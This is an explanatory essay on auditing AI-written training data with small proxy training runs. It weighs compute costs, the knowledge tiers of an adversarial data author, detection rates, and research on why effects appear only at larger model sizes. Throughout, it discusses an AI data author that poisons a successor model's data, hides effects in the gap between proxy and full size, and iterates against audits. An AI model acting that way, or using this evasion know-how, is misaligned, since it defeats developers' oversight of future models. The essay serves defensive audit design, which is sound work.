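# Designing small-scale training audits that an adversarial AI data author cannot anticipate

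## What is a proxy run, and why audit an AI data author with one?

A large language model learns its behaviour from data. It starts as a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training program changes step by step until the network predicts a vast body of text well. Later stages of training reward the model for good answers. The text is split into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and the most capable models train on trillions of them. Nobody can predict the finished model's behaviour by reading that much text, and a training run of that size costs too much to repeat.

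A proxy run is a cheaper training run, usually of a smaller model, that a developer uses to predict what the same data will do in the full run. The full run trains the full-size model on the whole dataset. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how frontier AI companies use proxy runs. A data team prepares several candidate datasets that differ in how strictly it filtered them, how many duplicates it removed or how it mixed the sources. It trains a small model on each candidate with identical settings, ranks the candidates by the results, and gives the best one to a second team, which tunes the settings for the large model.

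An audit uses the same practice to decide whether to approve the full training run. The auditor keeps the dataset fixed and trains one or more smaller models on it, or on a sample that keeps its proportions. Each model then takes the behaviour tests, a fixed set of prompts and tasks that check, for example, whether the model reports honestly on its own work or treats one company differently from all the others. The auditor extrapolates from the small models' scores to the full size, and the developer bases the decision on that forecast. Instead of throwing the data away after a refusal, the developer can drop one source or hold the run until someone has explained a strange result.

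Forecasting from a proxy run is harder in an audit than in an ordinary comparison of datasets. Data teams mostly compare datasets by validation loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it did not train on. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) notes that this loss changes smoothly as models and datasets grow. An auditor looks for a hidden effect, which is a change in the trained model's behaviour that the data's author wants and the developer does not. Such an effect may be limited to one topic or kind of task and leave the average loss unchanged.

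König and colleagues also supply a precise way to state what a proxy run estimates. Write $\psi$ for the training recipe (architecture, data, settings, random choices), $a$ for a change to that recipe, and $y$ for an outcome. The effect of the change is

$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[y(a) \mid \psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\emptyset) \mid \psi],$$

the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it. In an audit, $a$ is the inclusion of the suspect author's data and $y$ is a score on a behaviour test. The auditor wants $\tau$ for the full recipe $\psi$ but can only afford to measure it for a scaled-down recipe $\psi'$. Comparing a proxy trained with the data to a proxy trained without it gives a sound causal estimate at the small scale. Whether that estimate carries over to the large scale is a separate matter, and König and colleagues stress that no experiment on proxies alone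 can settle it; someone has to check at a larger scale.

When nobody is trying to fool the auditor, the gap between $\tau$ at $\psi'$ and $\tau$ at $\psi$ is just a technical problem, sometimes small and sometimes not. But an author who wants the data to have a hidden effect, and who knows how the developer makes the forecast, has a reason to widen the gap, so an adversarial audit has to account for this.

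### What a proxy costs

Training compute follows a common rule of thumb. For every token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition as the network makes its prediction, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, so four more. With $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens the total comes to

$$C \approx 6ND.$$

Developers usually train larger models on more text. If tokens grow in proportion to parameters, $D = kN$, then training compute is $C \approx 6kN^2$, which grows with the square of model size. A proxy at 1/10 of the full size needs 1% of the full run's compute, one at 1/3 needs about 11%, and one at 1/2 needs 25%. For example, a model of 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens needs about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and a proxy of 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens needs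 about $1.2 \times 10^{22}$.

Because training compute grows with the square of model size, adding a small proxy to an audit takes little extra compute, while enlarging the largest proxy takes much more. An auditor who already trains a proxy at 1/3 of full size can add another at 1/10 and raise the total only from about 11% to about 12% of the full run's compute. But a budget of 5% allows only a single proxy at no more than about 22% of full size, and doubling the budget raises that limit only to about 32%. The audit's compute therefore depends mostly on the top proxy size, the largest model size it trains. Adding a control run without the suspect data doubles the compute, as does adding a second run from a different seed, the random number that fixes a model's starting weights and the order of its data.

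Two other kinds of proxy shrink only the data or only the model, so compute falls in proportion to the reduction rather than with its square. König and colleagues describe the first kind, under-training, in which the developer keeps the parameter count and cuts the number of tokens. A full-size model trained on a tenth of the tokens uses 10% of the full run's compute, as does a model a tenth of the size trained on the entire dataset. Reducing both to a tenth uses 1%. Training on a proportional tenth of the data keeps each source's share, meaning the fraction of all tokens that comes from it, but cuts the dose, the absolute number of relevant examples, by a factor of ten.

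These figures count only arithmetic operations. The audit also requires behaviour tests and staff time, and it adds weeks of delay, which may well be the main drawback for a developer racing against competitors.

### Why the author may be an AI

The data author is the AI system that writes, selects or rewrites training data for another model. According to *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic already uses Claude models to help build future ones by generating training data, writing research code, monitoring other AI agents inside the company, and assessing the alignment of trained models (roughly, whether those models act as their developer intends). In August 2026 the company reported that its staff used two of its strongest models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2", "heavily" for coding, agentic work and data generation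 (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The word "heavily" does not specify what fraction of the next model's tokens an AI wrote.

Anthropic assesses the risk of such abuse. Its risk report on the Claude Mythos Preview model has a section on "Poisoning the training data of future models", and *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator thezvi (2026), identifies the same item as one of eight risk pathways in the company's August 2026 report. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) lists misaligned AI agents among those who might corrupt a model through its data, alongside nation-states, insiders and terrorist groups. One of the four lines of defence it recommends is data auditing, which it defines as filters that detect poisoned content and records of where data came from. A proxy run complements both by measuring what the data do to a model,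 which matters if no single document looks wrong.

Here, an AI "wants" a hidden effect if it chooses data in a way that reliably pushes the next model towards that effect, and adjusts when something stands in the way. This definition doesn't depend on any view about the AI's inner life.

No public source appears to document an AI deliberately writing data to pass a proxy audit. *RSI Control* (Zhou and Sehwag, 2026) reports the nearest evidence, from a staged test at the company Scale AI. Frontier models were told to plant hidden properties in a small successor model, and every model tested could do so in some of its runs, though none had to pass a proxy audit. Because the models were following instructions, the test is evidence that they can plant such properties but little evidence of whether they are inclined to.

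One could also argue that the worry is premature. According to thezvi, Anthropic thinks its present models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, because in evaluations they are poor at reasoning without leaving a trace and at disguising their actions. thezvi thinks this is probably true for now but will become less true, and that a model with such capabilities might also recognise an evaluation and adjust its behaviour. The lack of publicly reported incidents is little reassurance, since a harmful dataset that passed an audit undetected would leave no incident to report. The case for a proxy audit rests on opportunity, since AI systems already write training data and someone has to decide whether to train on it.

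Small runs have already informed that decision in at least one prominent case. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. It planned to hold the run while it carried out "smaller-scale training and evaluations to assess model behavior", tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment. OpenAI later said the run stayed on hold until 28 August.

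This is the structure of a proxy audit, with a small run acting as a gate for a large one, but it is not an audit of a data author. OpenAI was responding to a security incident and to early signs of dangerous hacking ability in a coming model. Its statement does not give the sizes of the smaller runs or the result that would have led it to cancel the large one. Anthropic later made a similar decision, without any mention of small runs. Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки* reports that the company moved the first training stage of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to strengthen security and alignment first. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposed waiting 14 days before a new frontier model helps create its successor. A wait like that would at least give the developer time to examine the data author before examining its data.

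### What the author knows

How well an audit works depends on what the author knows about it. Four levels are enough to tell most designs apart.

1. A careless author puts a hidden effect into the data and does nothing to conceal it from an audit.
2. An author at the second level knows that the developer runs proxies, but not which sizes, which behaviour tests or what score counts as a failure.
3. At the third level the author knows the exact method: the range of sizes, the tests, and the rule that turns scores into a verdict. Anything that the auditor draws at random afterwards stays unknown.
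4. At the fourth level the author knows the method and also sees the results of past audits.

A careless author is the easiest to catch. Results from the related problem of auditing finished models are somewhat encouraging, since Treutlein and colleagues report that an auditor identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it openly. But an audit designed only for careless authors protects only against clumsiness. An author can reach the second level through general reading alone, because papers such as Wang and colleagues' describe the practice publicly and may end up in any model's training data.

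The third level is plausible at Anthropic, where Claude models generate training data, write research code and assess trained models. The data author may therefore have read the audit's code, or written it. A developer can separate these roles, but it should plan for the third level unless it has reason to think the separation holds.

The fourth level adds feedback. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note that counts misaligned AI systems among the possible attackers, suggests that an attacker might gain a very strong advantage by iterating against the defender's auditing techniques. In that case, it suggests, companies might compartmentalize some details of their audits. The note leaves this advantage for experiments to establish, but it is hard to doubt that iterating helps the attacker. The amount of feedback also matters,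 because a pass-or-fail verdict conveys at most one bit per audit, while a full table of scores by model size and test conveys much more.

These levels describe only what an author knows about an audit. An author that knows every detail may still lack the skill to shape data finely enough to use that knowledge.

### How to score an audit

An auditor can compare designs partly by their detection and false-alarm rates. The detection rate is the probability that the audit flags a dataset that has a hidden effect, and the false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags a harmless one. An auditor can always improve one rate by moving the score at which a test counts as failed, but this worsens the other, so neither rate means much alone.

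False alarms add up across tests. If an audit runs 20 independent behaviour tests and each wrongly fails 1% of harmless datasets, the audit as a whole flags about 18% of them. False alarms also make up a larger share of flags when bad datasets are rare. Suppose one dataset in a hundred has a hidden effect, and the audit detects 80% of these but also flags 5% of harmless datasets. Out of 1,000 datasets, it flags 8 of the 10 bad ones and about 50 of the 990 harmless ones, so only about one flag in seven is correct. A flag should therefore start an investigation rather than automatically cancel the run, because a developer that cancelled a run at every flag would soon stop auditing.

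Another weakness of the detection rate is that it changes when the author adapts to the audit. An audit might catch nearly every careless author but hardly any who know the method, and an average over the two groups would describe neither. So the comparison also needs to measure how hard the audit is to evade, meaning how much precision, knowledge or effort an author needs for a hidden effect to pass the audit and still appear in the full run. The effect must appear in the full run to harm the developer, and one faint enough to pass every test may not.

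The critical size of an effect is the smallest model size at which a given dataset produces it. If the largest proxy is 1/10 the size of the full model, the audit misses any effect whose critical size falls in the tenfold range between them. Raising the largest proxy to 1/3 shrinks that range to threefold, but increases its compute from 1% to 11% of the full run. The AI data author then needs more precision to evade the audit. Evasion can also take knowledge and effort, and no common unit covers all three, so comparisons of how hard it is will often be rough.

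Four measures might raise it. The auditor can train proxies of several sizes and look for a trend that continues towards the full size, instead of relying on a single small model. Keeping the proxy size secret or choosing it at random prevents the author from knowing which size to tailor the dataset to. Training a full-size model on part of the data removes the difference in model size but leaves a difference in the amount of data. The auditor can also examine checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights saved partway through training, but this happens during the full run, when the developer is already paying for the model it wanted to vet.

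## How accurate are small runs when nobody is trying to fool them?

Small runs forecast average loss well. At the sizes that academic groups can afford to check, they also correctly predict which of two datasets is better about four times out of five. An audit, however, has to forecast a model's dispositions, meaning tendencies such as deceiving users or agreeing with whatever they say, and there is far less evidence on whether small runs can do that.

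Forecasts from small runs are somewhat wrong even when nobody has tampered with the data, and the size of that error limits what the audit can detect. An adversary doesn't need to disguise an effect smaller than this error, because the auditor can't distinguish it from chance or from the usual differences between small and large models.

The error has two parts. If $\hat\tau(\psi')$ is the auditor's measurement of the small-scale effect $\tau(\psi')$, and $\tau(\psi)$ is again the effect in the full run, then

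$$\hat\tau(\psi') - \tau(\psi) = \underbrace{\hat\tau(\psi') - \tau(\psi')}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\tau(\psi') - \tau(\psi)}_{\text{transfer gap}}.$$

Noise comes from random seeds and the limited number of test questions, so it shrinks as the auditor trains more proxies and asks more questions. Training more proxies of the same small size does not change the transfer gap.

### Average loss

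In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether data affect small and large models alike by training both on the same ten datasets. Six of the datasets came from a single source each, such as Wikipedia, and selection algorithms had assembled the other four. The large model had 760 million parameters, and the small ones started at 40 million. The researchers measured every model's loss on six test sets and checked whether the datasets that gave the small models a low loss did the same for the large one.

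The losses of small proxy models generally tracked those of the large model. The correlation was strong for a 57-million-parameter proxy, which used 175 times less compute than the large model. The smallest proxy was 19 times smaller than the large model and used about 370 times less compute. Its losses still tracked the large model's on four of the test sets, but the correlation was weaker on the other two, SQuAD (reading comprehension) and TriviaQA (general knowledge).

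Some proxies predicted results on tasks they could not do. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, small proxies scored no better than chance, yet their losses correlated highly with the large model's. This is possible because loss depends on the probability a model assigns to the right answer, which can rise well before that answer becomes the model's top choice. An auditor can likewise record how much probability a proxy assigns to a dishonest answer, instead of only counting how often it gives one.

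The experiment is less reassuring for an audit for two reasons. First, its ten datasets differ a great deal from one another, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. An auditor would compare one dataset with and without the suspect data, and those two versions may differ in only a small share of their tokens. Second, averages can conceal what happens on individual test items, and a hidden effect on one topic is more like a handful of items than an average over thousands. When Khaddaj and colleagues looked at single items, the small and large models' losses correlated highly on the great majority of those from HellaSwag but less well on those from SQuAD.

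### Choosing between two datasets

A data team usually wants to know which of two datasets will produce the better large model. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how often a small run predicts this correctly. They trained 1,050 models, covering 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and 25 datasets, with three seeds for each combination. For each of the 300 pairs of datasets, they checked whether the dataset that won at a small size also won at 1 billion parameters, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

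A proxy of 150 million parameters chose correctly about 80% of the time, using a little over 2% of the large model's compute. This is useful, since guessing would give 50%, but the proxy still put about 60 of the 300 pairs in the wrong order. Accuracy rose steadily with each multiplication of compute.

How well small runs predicted the ranking of datasets also depended heavily on the benchmark. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, they could do so with 100,000 times less compute than the large model used. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, almost nothing predicted the ranking except checkpoints from the 1-billion-parameter runs. Scoring the small models by the probability they gave the correct answer, instead of by accuracy, improved predictions on two coding benchmarks from near chance to about 80% correct, but did not help on two mathematics benchmarks. Behaviour tests probably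 vary as much, and an auditor can only learn which ones small runs predict well by comparing small runs with large models.

Magnusson and colleagues attribute much of this variation to how far a benchmark's scores move when only the seed changes and how widely its scores spread across datasets. Even at 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds reached 2 percentage points for some datasets on most tasks.

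That figure allows a rough estimate of the audit's floor. Suppose the auditor trains $n$ proxies with the suspect data and $n$ without, each with seed noise $\sigma$. For a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 80% on a single test, the smallest effect that the audit can reliably detect is about

$$\Delta_{\min} \approx (1.64 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}.$$

With $\sigma = 2$ points and one proxy of each kind, $\Delta_{\min}$ is about 7 points. Reducing it to 1 point takes about 50 proxies of each kind. At 1/10 of full size, each proxy uses 1% of the full run's compute, so those 100 proxies would use as much compute as the full run. A $\sigma$ of 2 points is at the high end for these benchmarks, and behaviour tests may be less noisy. But an audit with many tests needs a stricter threshold on each, which raises $\Delta_{\min}$.

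The transfer gap adds to this, because a ranking at one small size will be wrong if one dataset overtakes the other between that size and the full size. Magnusson and colleagues often saw such crossovers in their scaling trends but found them hard to separate from noise. The 80% success rate suggests that relatively few change the final ranking. They also tried eight ways of fitting a curve through several sizes and extrapolating, which could in principle predict a crossover. None of these led to better decisions than ranking the datasets at one size with the same compute.

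*Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports a recent reversal over a much smaller increase in model size. The experiment varied how many times a model trained on the same Wikipedia-derived text. At 35 million parameters, 36 repetitions gave a lower average loss than 24. At 80 million parameters, 24 repetitions gave the lower loss by 0.139 nat, a natural-logarithm unit researchers often use for loss. A ranking reverses when the difference between two options shifts against the small-size winner by more than its initial lead as model size increases. Measuring the small models more precisely improves the estimate of that lead but doesn't show how much the difference will change.

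### The learning rate

A proxy of adequate size can also mislead because of its settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. Wang and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM, a large web dataset, and on a version from which they had removed more repeated text. The original dataset gave better loss and benchmark scores at one common learning rate, but the version with less repeated text did better on both at a slightly higher rate.

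Wang and colleagues explain the reversal with a single training step. Let $\ell$ be the loss on the training data, $\ell_{\text{val}}$ the validation loss and $\eta$ the learning rate. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its slope and curvature, gives the change in validation loss after one step:

$$\Delta \ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla \ell_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla \ell + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, \nabla \ell^{T} H \nabla \ell.$$

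The alignment $g = \nabla \ell_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla \ell$ measures how well a step that lowers the training loss also lowers the validation loss. The term $h = \nabla \ell^{T} H \nabla \ell$, where the matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the validation loss, measures how much that curvature reduces this gain when the step is long. The gain grows with the step size $\eta$, while the curvature penalty grows with $\eta^2$.

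Suppose dataset A has $g = 1$ and $h = 4$, while dataset B has $g = 0.8$ and $h = 1$. At $\eta = 0.1$, A lowers the loss by 0.08 and B by 0.075, so A looks better. At $\eta = 0.2$, A lowers it by 0.12 and B by 0.14, so B does. The ranking changes at

$$\eta^* = \frac{2(g_A - g_B)}{h_A - h_B} \approx 0.13.$$

At a very small learning rate, the curvature term almost vanishes and alignment alone determines the order. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training proxies at rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They tested this on 23 datasets, tuning the large model's settings separately for each one, as a developer would. With a tiny learning rate, the rank correlation between a 125-million-parameter proxy and a tuned 1-billion-parameter model exceeded 0.95, where 1 means an identical order and 0 an unrelated one. With standard rates and a different large model as the target, the correlation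 was below 0.75, and for many individual kinds of text it was close to zero or negative.

The same work raises a doubt about the 80% figure in *DataDecide*, which used one fixed training configuration for all models of a given size. Wang and colleagues argue that conclusions from such a setup may hold only for those settings. An audit has the same problem if the training team retunes the learning rate after the audit approves the data, because the audit's forecast was for a run without that change.

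It is less clear that an audit should adopt the tiny learning rate. The method works because the proxy's loss mostly reflects how closely the training text resembles the validation text. That resemblance is a sensible basis for ranking datasets by quality, but a hidden effect may have little to do with it. The full run will also use a normal learning rate, which brings back the curvature effects that the tiny rate suppresses. A model that has taken only tiny steps has also learned less, and may be too weak for the behaviour tests to be informative. An auditor who uses the tiny rate to get a more stable ranking would probably also need to train a second proxy at a standard rate.

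### From loss to dispositions

None of these studies used a target model larger than about 1 billion parameters, but there is evidence on predicting loss at larger scales. König and colleagues report that DeepSeek accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from proxies that used 1,000 times less compute. They also cite several reports that such scaling laws hold only while the mix of training data stays the same. An audit has to predict what happens when the data change, so these reports are more relevant to it than DeepSeek's success.

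Even accurate forecasts of loss would not be enough to detect a hidden effect. If the effect concerns a topic that makes up one in 10,000 tokens of the validation text, changing the loss on that topic by a full nat moves the average by only 0.0001 nat, over a thousand times less than the gap in the repetition experiment. Benchmark accuracy can also miss hidden effects, because a model can answer science questions correctly and still deceive its users. And if an effect appears only in models larger than the largest proxy, no test on the proxies will reveal it.

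In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test of forecasting dispositions. They fine-tuned 17 models, which means training finished models further on a small dataset. Some of the 32 datasets showed a particular fault, such as flattering users who propose bad business plans, and others were harmless. They then measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour, using 200 multiple-choice questions for each, and recorded whether each kind had clearly increased.

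In one condition, leading language models forecast these results for the five strongest models. Without seeing any training outcomes, they reached an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.64. AUROC is the probability that a forecaster assigns a higher risk to a random case in which the misbehaviour increased than to a random case in which it did not, so guessing gives 0.5. When the forecasters were also shown how weaker models had behaved after training on the same data, the AUROC rose to between 0.72 and 0.76. Results from weaker models therefore help predict how stronger ones behave, but the forecasters still put about one such pair in four in the wrong order. Most of the improvement came from the first weaker model, and adding more than about seven brought no further improvement. A simple statistical model that used an AI's reading of the data, without any test training on them, did slightly better, at 0.80.

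Chen and colleagues also estimated why misbehaviour increased in some cases and not in others. The dataset accounted for 33% of the variation, the model for 19% and the kind of misbehaviour for 8%. The remaining 40% came from particular combinations of model and dataset and from measurement noise. If much of that 40% comes from the combinations, there is a transfer gap in dispositions, meaning that the same data can corrupt one model and leave another largely unaffected.

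The experiment differs from a proxy audit in ways that could make its forecasts more or less accurate than an audit's. Chen and colleagues ranked models by a general capability score, so the weaker models are not scaled-down copies of the stronger ones. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters, for example, counts as weaker than a Qwen model with 9 billion. A proxy from the same family as the full model might forecast better. On the other hand, fine-tuning on 1,000 examples is a much smaller intervention than pretraining, the long first stage of training, and König and colleagues warn against using one as a stand-in for the other. In privacy research, repeated fine-tuning overstates how much private data a model leaks, because models soon forget much of what they see only once in pretraining. The multiple-choice questions are also a proxy. When Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to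 remove harmful training examples, results on these questions often improved, but open-ended conversations showed no clear improvement.

Other fine-tuning studies suggest that dispositions transfer less regularly than loss does. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared 121 fine-tuned versions of one Qwen model with 92 of a similarly sized Gemma model. The average shift for the same category of misbehaviour could differ between the two models in both size and direction. In many categories, the versions also varied by more than the average shift. This is a good reason to build proxies with the full model's architecture and training recipe.

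A larger proxy is not always better, either. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly bad examples, such as harmful advice on one subject, makes a model misbehave broadly. It scored each training example by its influence on this outcome in one model, then used the scores to filter another model's training data. The scores were generally useful across model sizes, but they sometimes transferred better in one direction between two models than in the other, and transfer did not improve steadily with the size of the model that supplied the scores. Khaddaj and colleagues found a more regular pattern in image classifiers, where proxies up to 1,000 times smaller scored the influence of training images almost as well as the large model did. Emergent misalignment is itself irregular. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), only 2 of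 12 open models developed it consistently across seeds.

Rare behaviour is hard to forecast even within a single model, with no transfer gap. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) used a sample of 44 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a forbidden first word in larger sets of prompts. For all eleven models, the forecast was too low at some of the set sizes tested. At each model's worst set size, the typical shortfall was a factor of 5 for a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model and a factor of 246 for the 27-billion-parameter one, but there was no general trend across model sizes. A proxy audit faces this sampling problem as well as the change of scale.

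No study from 2026 appears to have tested whether small pretraining runs forecast the dispositions of a larger model trained on the same data. Cost is one likely reason. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) investigated how pretraining data affect later misalignment, but its budget only allowed it to vary those data for a model about the size of GPT-2 small (about 125 million parameters). *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which changed the alignment-related text in pretraining data, says it is unknown how such interventions scale, but cites earlier work suggesting that the influence of pretraining grows with model size and the quantity of data. If so, a small proxy would tend to understate a hidden effect of pretraining.

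Researchers could begin to fill the gap with the *DataDecide* models, which are public and need only new behaviour tests. But the largest has 1 billion parameters and may be too weak to show some of the dispositions that worry developers most, such as a tendency to sabotage long tasks.

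## Why can an effect be absent from a small run and present in a large one?

Some hidden effects will be absent from a proxy because it lacks the ability to show them. Another cause, and the one best supported by experiments, is limited capacity. A small model can fail to learn something that would easily fit in its parameters, because using those parameters for the rest of the data reduces average loss more. A larger model trained on the same mixture may learn it almost completely.

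### The critical size

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) give the clearest demonstration in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They generated 320,000 biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and mixed them with web text. They trained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens of the mixture. To test recall, they gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it completed the sentence correctly.

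The biographies made up 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the training tokens. At each share, recall stayed near zero up to a critical model size and then rose quickly to above 60%. The critical size was smaller when the share was larger. An auditor whose largest proxy model was below the critical size would have concluded that the biographies had no effect.

The share of biographies in the training data also has a threshold. In a model with 70 million parameters, recall was 0.4% at a 20% share, about what guessing gives, and 0.8% at 25%, but it reached 7.3% at 30% and 58.1% at 45%. Gu and colleagues repeated these runs with three seeds, and the standard deviation was never much above 3 percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the rise. They found similar thresholds in models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, although with far fewer biographies and much shorter training.

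Longer training does not always let a small model catch up. Gu and colleagues extended the 70-million-parameter run at a 20% share from 32 billion to 512 billion tokens, and recall remained near zero even though the model saw each biography about 3,000 times. More training did help at higher shares, but the amount needed grew very quickly as the share fell. At a 25% share, the model needed more than twice as many steps to reach 40% recall as predicted by an exponential curve fitted to the higher shares.

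Another comparison in the same paper varied the biographies' share of the data while holding their dose fixed. Three models of 70 million parameters were trained on the biographies equally often, but with different amounts of web text in between. Recall was 0.5% when the biographies made up 20% of the data, 40% when they made up 40%, and 87% when they made up 80%. A model of this size therefore has room for most of the biographies, and it fails to learn them at a 20% share because of the other data in the mixture.

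Scoring answers by their probability helped on HellaSwag, but it probably would not fix the audit, because Gu and colleagues saw the same abrupt change in validation loss, which depends directly on those probabilities. The pattern also held when they changed the batch size (how many examples go into each training step), the learning rate and its schedule. Learning was slower at the lowest of the three learning rates they tried, which is another reason to be cautious about the very low rates that Wang and colleagues recommend for ranking datasets.

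The same thresholds in model size and share also appear when a model learns a procedure. Gu and colleagues trained models to find the largest of 30 numbers, using a modified mathematics dataset that contained the task. When that dataset made up 50% of the training data, a model of 70 million parameters reached 60% accuracy after fewer than 3,500 distinct examples. The task has about $10^{60}$ possible inputs, so the model must have learned a procedure rather than memorized the answers. A procedure is closer to a behaviour than a birth date is, but it is still a skill, and nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment with a disposition such as dishonesty.

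### The knapsack argument

Gu and colleagues explain the thresholds by comparing training to the knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited size with the most valuable goods. The size of the bag corresponds to the model's capacity, the amount of information its parameters can store. The value of a piece of information is how much storing it lowers the average loss. They assume that training lasts long enough for the model to make the best use of its capacity.

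Suppose that a source of separate facts has share $r$, and that each fact comes up with frequency $p$ within that source. Storing one more bit about these facts lowers the overall loss by $rp$, and this gain stays the same until the model has stored all of them. The rest of the data is web text, with share $1-r$. The loss on web text falls with capacity $M$ along a curve of the form $C + AM^{-\alpha}$, where $A$, $C$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The first bits devoted to web text are therefore very valuable, and each further bit is worth less than the one before. Using the next bit for the facts lowers the loss more only if

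$$rp > (1-r)\,A\alpha\, M^{-(\alpha+1)}.$$

In a small model, the right-hand side is large and web text takes up all of the capacity. As $M$ grows, the right-hand side shrinks until the two gains are equal at the critical size. Beyond that size, additional capacity goes to the facts until the model has stored them all, so recall rises abruptly rather than gradually.

The five answers in each biography contain about 46 bits of information, so all 320,000 biographies contain about 15 million bits, not counting the names. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that a model can store about 2 bits per parameter, so a 70-million-parameter model could store about 140 million bits. By this rough calculation, the biographies would fill only about a tenth of the model's capacity. But when they make up 20% of the training data, using that tenth to store more about web text lowers the loss further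 than using it for biographies.

For small shares, $1-r$ is close to 1, and solving for the share at which the two gains are equal gives

$$r_{\text{crit}} \propto \frac{1}{p\,M^{\alpha+1}}.$$

The critical share therefore falls slightly faster than model size rises. To test this, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared with different frequencies, and gave the whole set a 1% share. For each model size, they found the threshold frequency below which recall dropped under 80%. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of 1.152. A separate fit to the web-text loss gave $\alpha \approx 0.283$, so the predicted power was $1 + \alpha \approx 1.283$, which is fairly close.

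For an example, take a source whose critical share in the full-size model is 0.1%. With the measured exponent, a proxy at 1/10 of full size has a critical share of

$$0.1\% \times 10^{1.152} \approx 1.4\%.$$

If the source's actual share is 0.5%, the full-size model learns it and the proxy does not. The audit misses the source at any share between 0.1% and 1.4%. For a proxy at 1/3 of full size, the critical share is about 0.35%, so this proxy would learn the source. The theoretical exponent gives critical shares of 1.9% for the smaller proxy and 0.41% for the larger one, which lead to the same conclusions. The larger proxy covers most of the range that the smaller one misses, but it needs far more compute.

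Under the same law, halving a source's share raises its critical size by a factor of about 1.8, and cutting the share to a tenth raises it by about 7. A small proxy is therefore most likely to miss small sources.

### How far the law extends

The biographies are unusually uniform because every fact has the same form and appears equally often. Material in real sources varies in difficulty and frequency. Gu and colleagues expect the jump to be less visible in a mixed source such as Wikipedia, where each piece of knowledge may have its own threshold. An auditor would then see the average rise gradually as models grow, even though individual items still switch from unlearned to learned.

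Gu and colleagues found some support for the law in finished models from the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families. They asked the models about subjects of varying popularity, using Wikipedia page views as a proxy for how often each subject appears in training data. Larger models could answer questions about more obscure subjects, roughly along a power law, but the exponent differed between families. When they used the same relationship to estimate GPT-4's size, they got 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion. An auditor who tried to calculate the critical size of an effect in real data might face similar uncertainty.

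Two other 2026 papers develop the idea that sources compete for capacity. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) adds model size to a formula for predicting loss from a data mixture. It infers from training losses that the capacity devoted to mathematics and to general knowledge does not grow in proportion as models get larger. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) assumes, as an acknowledged idealization, that sources share a core of common knowledge and differ in their rare, specialised knowledge. Under that assumption, a hidden effect confined to an unusual topic would belong to the rare knowledge, which small models are the least likely to acquire.

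Capacity may be only part of the explanation. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text with two artificial tasks inserted at controlled rates, from about 1,000 examples per batch down to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks. They attribute this to interference, meaning that training on common text undoes what a small model has just learned from a rare example. A large model has already learned the common text well, so further training on it changes the parameters less, and the model retains what it learned from the rare example until it sees the next one.

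Two of their measurements support this account. The models learned the task less well when its examples were inserted in larger, more widely spaced groups at the same overall frequency. They also compared the direction in which ordinary text pushed the relevant parameters with the direction the task required. The two often overlapped by chance in a 20-million-parameter model but were almost unrelated in a 1-billion-parameter model.

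Huang and colleagues treat interference and limits on what a model can represent as complementary explanations. They tested no models larger than 4 billion parameters. Under both explanations, rarer material needs a larger model, so an auditor can set the largest proxy size without choosing between them. But interference is an additional reason to preserve the order and spacing of the data, because a proxy trained on a source's examples in concentrated blocks may learn less from them than if they were spread evenly.

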